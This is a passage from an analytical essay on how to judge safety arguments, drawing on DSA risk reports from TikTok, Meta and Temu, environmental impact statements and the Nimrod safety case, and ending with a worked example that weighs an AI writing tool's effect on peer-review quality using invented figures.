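Companies were still publishing their 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominates the reports and that most companies now compare their practices with the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Generative AI, previously treated as an emerging threat, is now part of most risk categories. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

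Many of the figures are hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear how many AI-generated videos users posted in total. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if the total was 80 million, but only about 10% if it was 750 million.

Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and risk adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first negative rating evidently had not changed the company's position.

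Earlier reports had similar weaknesses. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress between the first set of reports and the second, published in November 2025, in how companies dealt with risks to elections and public debate. An official overview of the first reports nevertheless described the companies' measures as effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises that overview as largely a descriptive compilation. An overview that only compiles companies' own claims adds no evidence that those claims are true.

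Some companies had better evidence than they published. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the assessments by Meta and TikTok with internal documents released in American lawsuits. Often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as break reminders and parental controls. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder, and TikTok's leadership had at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Many of these documents come from filings by plaintiffs, who had every reason to pick the most damaging ones. The adoption figures still matter, because if 2% of minors use a tool and they are at average risk, it can remove at most 2% of the harm.

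### How TikTok arrived at "Medium"

TikTok's 2025 assessment covers a harm much like those in the earlier sections. The app's "For You" feed learns what people watch and shows them more of it. One video about dieting may be harmless, but watching two hundred in a row may be harmful, especially for a teenager who is already unhappy with their body. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that repeated viewing may damage wellbeing even when every video complies with its rules.

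*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how TikTok assessed the risk. TikTok rated the severity of the harm Medium-High and its probability Likely, which gave a risk of Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. The main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to stop the feed from showing a run of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition.

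To support the Medium rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. TikTok would have removed the same number of rule-breaking videos whether dispersion worked perfectly or not at all. In the terms of the smoking debate, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the removal figures shouldn't change anyone's mind about dispersion.

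Isola finds other gaps. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It gives little information about what people see after a first video on a sensitive theme. It measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether those people then see fewer such videos. It also gives one set of ratings, for adults and minors together, to a category that also includes excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Those ratings could hide a severe risk to a small group of teenagers, much as a court's median hid a fourfold wait for one claimant in ten. ECNL (2026), a civil-society group, could not verify TikTok's Medium rating for fundamental rights either, because the company published no substantive information about how it reached that rating.

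These critics were working from the published version, and the Act lets companies leave confidential material out of it, so TikTok may have had better evidence. A suitable measure would be the share of viewing sessions in which, for example, more than five of any twenty consecutive videos concern the same sensitive theme. TikTok could compare that share between users who have dispersion and users who don't.

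TikTok had apparently set up such a comparison. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One user in that group was a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022. Withholding a safeguard from children who don't know they are in an experiment is hard to defend once there is good reason to think it protects them. A phased release that started with the highest-risk users would still allow some comparison, with less risk to users. But a company that has already made the comparison has little excuse for citing removals instead of the results.

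### What the Commission decided

The European Commission has twice challenged TikTok's reasoning on closely related grounds. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that the company had not adequately assessed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

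Nine months later, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, about the feed's tendency to draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Martin reports that investigators examined about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal.

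TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). By early December, the Commission had made no final decision on either set of findings. If it confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's case, at least as made public, also has gaps. Officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the 20,000 videos were typical. The findings concern how TikTok assessed and reduced a risk, and do not establish how many people became ill because of the feed. TikTok, which has a strong interest in finding errors, can examine the Commission's file.

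The Commission has already reached a final decision against another company, Temu, which it fined €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. It found that the shopping platform had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu also failed to assess properly how its recommender systems could spread illegal products (Slaughter and May, *European Commission fines Temu 200 million under the DSA*). Temu disagreed with the decision (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). In October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to analyse its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European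 digital law*, 2026).

Illegal products are easier to measure than sadness, because an inspector can order a toy and test it. The Temu decision still establishes that a company can break the law by arguing badly about a risk. Comparing one year's assessment with the next can also reveal a bad argument. On 3 December, the European Commission noted in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements and that this risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. If a company reports the same risk and similar safeguards every year, a reviewer should ask what the safeguards have achieved.

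### How a significant impact becomes insignificant

Environmental assessors have been writing such documents for much longer, so inexperience can't fully explain the problem. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, read 68 statements about large projects in British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The typical statement reported two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts.

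In about a fifth of the statements, the assessors judged each impact before and after mitigation, meaning the measures that would reduce it. These statements listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed mitigation, and the assessors judged 425 of them (95%) not significant after mitigation. Yet Singh and colleagues found no statement in the whole sample that assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. In a typical statement, 5% to 11% of the measures came with phrases such as "where feasible", so readers could not tell whether the developer would carry them out.

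Every statement relied on professional judgement to decide whether most or all of the impacts were significant, and 69% did not clearly describe the criteria. Experts have to use judgement, and a good ecologist's opinion about a wetland is useful, but a reader cannot check that opinion without knowing what would have changed it.

The periods were also often too short. Mines can leak acid water for decades or centuries after they close. Eight of the nine mining statements that covered this danger covered only the short term, and most stopped within four years of closure.

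Singh and colleagues acknowledge a more favourable explanation for the low number of significant impacts. Companies may drop or redesign their worst projects before anyone writes a statement. That could well explain some of the low number, but not the missing evidence about mitigation. The study examined only documents, not rivers and forests, so it can't establish how many of the 425 judgements were wrong. Someone could find out by visiting a random sample of the finished projects.

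### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 is the best-known failure of a safety case. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which reported in 2009.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the people working on it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left roughly 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work without reading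 BAE Systems' reports.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will nearly always find something that supports the argument. Leveson would have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

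Her criticism fits the documents above well. TikTok, for example, looked for figures about safety and found figures on removals. Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger she describes and propose two remedies, independent review and an active search for defeaters.

Independent review helps only if the reviewers actually check the argument. QinetiQ being a separate company made no difference. A regulator should ask reviewers for the list of doubts they raised and what happened to each one, since a signature on its own shows very little. As with research, the developer should pay the reviewers but not choose them. Under Article 37, the platform both pays and chooses them.

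To search for defeaters, reviewers try to think of every way a claim could be false and then look for evidence that rules each one out. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring confidence by counting. If reviewers have listed ten doubts and eliminated eight, confidence in the claim is eight out of ten. This score shows how much work the reviewers have done. It doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because a single remaining doubt could be enough to defeat it. The score also depends on how many doubts the reviewers think of, so a team that stops after listing two and eliminates both gets a perfect score.

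A method from wildlife biology gives a rough check on that. Two reviewers read the same argument without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12 gaps, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the gaps, there are

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

in total. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some gaps are hard for everyone to see, or if both reviewers trained in the same field. A clerk and a statistician would make a better pair than two statisticians.

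### Five questions in order

Most of the failures in this section would have come to light if someone had asked five questions.

| Question | Sign of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence measure what the claim says? | The figure would look the same if the claim were false | TikTok cited removals as evidence about permitted videos |
| Did anyone set the margin first? | A word such as "Medium" replaces the number, or the number first appears alongside the result | Most environmental statements had no clear criteria for significance |
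| Could the study have detected the harm? | The author reports no effect, but not how large an effect the study could have missed | Most mining assessments stopped within four years of closure |
| Does the argument count other contributors? | The total includes only the author's own product | None of the 68 environmental statements proposed extra measures against cumulative effects |
| Who could prove the author wrong, and do they have the data? | Only the author, or people the author chose, can repeat the analysis | Meta and TikTok left out their own figures on safety tools |

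Asking the questions in this order saves work. A reviewer can answer the first two from the document alone and the third with some arithmetic, while the last two require figures and answers from other people. Calculating a study's statistical power is also pointless if the study measured the wrong thing.

Suppose the developer of the county court assistant submits this argument. Its filter blocked 40,000 drafts that cited non-existent cases. An audit of 500 judgments, half from courts where nobody uses the assistant, found no significant increase in major defects. The remaining risk to the accuracy of judgments is therefore low.

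**The evidence.** The claim is about judgments, but the 40,000 blocked drafts only measure how often the filter blocked something. If the assistant started inventing more cases, the filter would block more drafts and the figure would look even better, so the reviewer should disregard it. The audit does measure judgments, so the reviewer should examine it more closely.

A "low" margin could mean an increase of 1% or of 50%. The reviewer should ask for the number and for proof of when it was chosen, such as an entry in a public register from before the audit. If the developer can't provide them, the audit can still be useful, but the reviewer should report the range of increases the audit can't rule out and let the public body that ranks the court's interests decide whether that range is tolerable.

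The reviewer should check whether the study was large enough to detect the harm. If 4% of judgments have major defects without the assistant, the auditors would expect about ten in each half of the sample. If the assistant doubled the rate, they would expect about 20 against 10, and the usual test would miss a difference of that size slightly more than half the time. The developer could therefore probably have reported "no significant increase" even if the assistant had doubled the number of bad judgments. The reviewer should also check when the judgments were made, because an audit of judgments from the assistant's first three months can't detect harm that begins once the staff are overworked.

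Rival assistants may contribute to the same harm, and people in the comparison courts may be using them. The reviewer should therefore ask what share of filings in each group of courts was drafted with any AI tool. If the developer doesn't know, it should limit its claim to its own product.

Anyone who wants to test the claim needs both the developer's records and the court's. The reviewer should ask the developer to name an outside group that has both, then telephone that group to ask whether the data arrived and whether it was complete enough to repeat the audit. If no such group exists, the developer cannot cite the lack of contrary findings as evidence for the claim.

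## A worked safety argument: AI writing tools and peer review

Peer review faces much the same problem as the county court, and the public data on it are better. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers can post papers that haven't been peer reviewed, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, reaching 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363.

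On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were sending in so many low-quality papers that other people's papers could wait days or weeks for a moderator (Gault, 2026). Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, but the cap will do little if most of the growth comes from ordinary authors who each write slightly more.

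arXiv's moderators only screen papers, but journals are under strain too. Journals that use ScholarOne, a system for handling manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, up 7%, and the first quarter of 2026 was 33% above the same quarter a year earlier, as Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports. For every paper they accept, editors now turn away 2.49 others without review, up from 1.69 in 2022. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes one such refusal, in which the journal explained that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace".

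Reviewers use AI as well. Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI writing, judged that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were fully AI-generated, and it found signs of AI in more than half (*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026)). AI detectors make mistakes, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* points out that reviewers were overloaded for years before they had AI writing tools.

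*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at another such conference, ICML 2026, comparing a ban on AI in reviewing with a policy that allowed limited help. Pangram's software rated only 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

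Acceptance rates were similar under the two policies, at 27.0% and 26.5%. This is weak evidence that AI leaves peer review unharmed, because many reviewers in both groups used AI and nobody checked whether the reviews were correct. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. None of these figures shows whether AI has made published papers less reliable, which a safety argument for a writing tool has to address.

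### The provider's claim and who sets the limits

Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts and edits research papers. All figures in this example are invented. Journals in the field receive 100,000 submissions a year and accept 25,000. The field has 50,000 reviewers and each submission needs three reviews, so reviewers write an average of six a year. Authors use the tool for 10% of papers, and the company wants permission to expand to 30%.

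The argument's top claim is that, over the next two years, authors can use the tool for up to 30% of the field's papers without making journals materially worse at keeping out serious errors. The claim doesn't cover other things people want from peer review, such as fairness to newcomers and recognition of original ideas, so the company can't cite the argument as evidence about those.

A council of journals, funders and researchers sets the limits before anyone collects data. It places the burden of proof on the company.

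The main indicator is the share of accepted papers in which reviewers find a serious error when they reread the paper without knowing who wrote it or how. The baseline, invented for this example, is 5% of accepted papers. The council defines a serious error as one that would change a main conclusion if corrected. The definition is strict because small mistakes are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes in each.

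The second indicator is the number of reviews each reviewer writes in a year. The council sets a limit of eight, the highest load at which past audits still found serious errors in about 5% of papers.

### Testing the papers

The company gives the tool to a random half of the research groups that have asked for it and makes the others wait. The re-reviewers then compare accepted papers from the two halves. The formula from the diabetes trials gives the number of errors they need to find, assuming the tool is harmless.

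| Relative risk to rule out | Serious errors needed | Papers to re-review | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | About 2,400 | Use for up to 10% of papers |
| 1.3 | 611 | About 12,200 | Use for up to 30% of papers |

The company has already passed the first stage. The second requires more than 24,000 reviews, with two reviewers for each paper. That is over a quarter of the number that ICML's main track needed in 2026. At 10% use, authors publish only 2,500 papers a year with the tool, so collecting the 6,100 for that half of the comparison takes almost two and a half years. arXiv's submissions doubled in less time than that, and the company will want to update its tool before the trial ends.

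The council could save time by accepting a weaker standard of proof. If nobody had strong expectations beforehand, a 95% interval that ends exactly at the margin leaves about a 2.5% chance that the true increase is larger. By the earlier rule for weighing errors, that standard suits a council that considers wrongly permitting the tool 39 times as bad as wrongly restricting it. If the council considered it only nine times as bad, it could accept a 10% chance, and about 380 errors in 7,600 papers would be enough.

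AI could do the first reading. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. For the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure how often the systems reported errors that weren't there.

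Such false alarms can hide harm. Suppose the re-reviewers catch 70% of serious errors but also wrongly flag 5% of sound papers. If the tool raises the true error rate from 5% to 6.5%, they flag 8.25% of papers without the tool and about 9.2% with it. A 30% increase then looks like a 12% increase, and a tool that should fail may pass. Human experts therefore need to confirm every error that the AI systems report.

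### From the margin to a number of papers

In the trial, re-reviewers confirm 314 serious errors in papers written with the tool and 297 in the same number of papers written without it. The relative risk is 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.23, so the tool passes.

If the true relative risk were as high as the 1.3 margin and authors used the tool for 30% of papers, the attributable fraction would be 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. Journals would publish about 1,360 seriously flawed papers a year, and the tool would account for about 110 of them.

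Other companies sell similar tools. If authors used such a tool for 90% of papers and each tool only just met the margin, the attributable fraction would be 0.27/1.27, or about 21%, which is roughly 340 flawed papers a year.

### The harm that reaches both halves of the trial

A larger problem is that papers in both halves of the trial go to the same reviewers. Suppose submissions double to 200,000 over the next two years, while the number of reviewers grows by 10%, to 55,000. Each reviewer's load then rises by 82%, from 6 reviews a year to 10.9, and authors who never use AI get the same tired reviewers as everyone else.

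If those reviewers let more errors through, the share of flawed papers might rise from 5% to 7% in both halves, and the trial would show a relative risk of 1. If the journals still accepted 25,000 papers a year, they would publish 500 more flawed ones, over four times as many as the company's tool could cause at the 1.3 margin. This is the same kind of interference as in the court queue. Auditors could detect the rise by re-reviewing papers written without AI from before and after the surge, though they would still have to work out what caused it.

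The trial can, however, measure how much the tool adds to reviewers' load. Research groups with the tool submitted twice as many papers as groups without it, so about half of the papers drafted with it would not otherwise exist.

The council can use this to divide a limit for the whole sector. A pool of 55,000 reviewers doing eight reviews each can handle about 146,700 submissions a year. Without AI tools, authors would submit about 110,000. The council holds 6,700 of the difference in reserve and shares the remaining 30,000 among the providers. Their tools are expected to add 90,000, so each provider must cut its expected addition by two thirds. This company would add 30,000 at 30% use, so its allowance is 10,000.

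Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap because it makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time volunteers have. The same objection applies to the council's limit, and it has some force, since a paper written with AI's help may be good. But without a limit, good papers also sit unread in a growing backlog. The council's limit at least rises when the field finds more reviewers, and a company that wants a larger allowance can pay for some. To submit 20,000 papers above its allowance, the company in this example would have to fund 60,000 reviews, which would take 7,500 new reviewers doing eight reviews each.

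### The argument in full

The top claim depends on six others.

1. **The tool raises the share of accepted papers with a serious error by less than 30%.**
   - Evidence: the trial's interval of 0.91 to 1.23.
   - Defeaters: Groups without the tool may have used a rival's. If they did so for 40% of their papers and the rival was equally harmful, a true relative risk of 1.3 would look like 1.16. The company should survey those groups anonymously, since the ICML trial showed that a ban alone does not stop people. A major update to the tool would also make the result out of date.

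2. **Re-reviewers find serious errors equally well in both halves.**
   - Evidence: a test with planted errors, in which they caught 72% in papers written with the tool and 74% in the others.
   - Defeaters: Smooth writing may hide real errors better than planted ones. If re-reviewers caught 80% of the errors in papers without the tool but only 60% in papers with it, an increase of a third would vanish. The tool might also leave out failed experiments, and omissions are what every AI system in Litvak's test missed.

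3. **At 30% use, the tool accounts for at most about 8% of serious errors.**
   - Evidence: the 1.3 margin and the company's records of use.
   - Defeaters: This is a share, so the number of flawed papers could still grow if journals accepted more papers. Authors might also use the tool for more than 30%.

4. **The tool adds no more than 10,000 submissions a year.**
   - Evidence: the trial's comparison of how many papers each group submitted, and a cap on the number of papers the company's customers can draft.
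   - Defeaters: The groups that asked for the tool first may be unusually productive with it. The company also can't tell from its own records which drafts authors submitted, so an independent body has to match them with the journals' records.

5. **Reviewers write no more than eight reviews each a year, on average.**
   - Evidence: the council's allowances and monthly figures from journals.
   - Defeaters: Another provider may exceed its allowance, or fewer people may agree to review. An average can hide a specialty in which a few experts review everything. Reviewers may also keep up by handing the reading to AI. Some in the ICML survey gave excessive workload as a reason for breaking the rules.

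6. **If the load approaches the limit, people will act in time.**
   - Evidence: a trigger at 7.2 reviews per reviewer. On the forecast, the load rises by about 0.2 a month, and reporting and response take four months. At the trigger, the company's chief risk officer must stop opening new accounts within a week, and the council must cut every provider's allowance within three months.
   - Defeaters: Journals may report late, so missing figures should also stop new accounts. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing may resist the cuts, and authors may switch to models that run on their own computers.

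### What the council should decide

The evidence supports the claim that the tested version of the tool raises the share of flawed papers by less than 30%. The council can accept that for two years, provided the anonymous survey finds little use of rival tools in the other half of the trial.

The company can justify only a conditional claim about load. Its 10,000 extra submissions fit within the limit as long as all other AI tools together add no more than 20,000, authors submit no more than 110,000 papers without AI, and at least 55,000 people keep reviewing.

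Only the council can argue that peer review will keep working. The company cannot show this by itself, because the outcome depends on its competitors, on universities that reward people for publishing more, and on volunteers whom it doesn't employ.

The council should therefore refuse the expansion to 30%, under which the company would draft 60,000 papers a year and add 30,000 submissions. It can let the company draft 20,000 papers, twice as many as now, if the other providers accept their allowances. If they don't, the forecast load of 10.9 exceeds the limit, and the council should keep every provider at its present level.

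### When the number of reviewers grows faster

The refusal depends heavily on the forecast that the number of reviewers will grow by only 10%. Suppose submissions still double but more people agree to review.

| Growth in reviewers | Reviewers | Reviews each per year | Expansion to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55,000 | 10.9 | Refuse |
| 50% | 75,000 | 8.0 | Permit, with nothing in reserve |
| 200% | 150,000 | 4.0 | Permit |

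The last row has a precedent. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000, but the committee that oversees its peer review tripled, to 28,000 members. The number of papers per member therefore fell by about a third.

A conference can recruit authors as reviewers more easily than a journal can, but new reviewers may be less experienced. If they missed more errors than experienced reviewers do, the load would look fine while the share of flawed papers rose. The rise would again occur in both halves of any trial. Before approving the expansion, the council should give new and experienced reviewers the same papers with planted errors and compare how many each group catches.

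AI reviewers could have a similar effect. If an AI review replaced one of the three human reviews, 55,000 people would write 7.3 reviews each, which is within the limit. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviewers were well-paid experts. They also cite a comparison on 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. AAAI's 2026 conference gave 22,977 papers an AI review without replacing any of the human reviews.

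A model that reviews papers it helped to write may miss its own mistakes. The council should therefore test AI reviewers on errors that the company's tool has made. If the reviewers miss too many, the council should use models from a different company.
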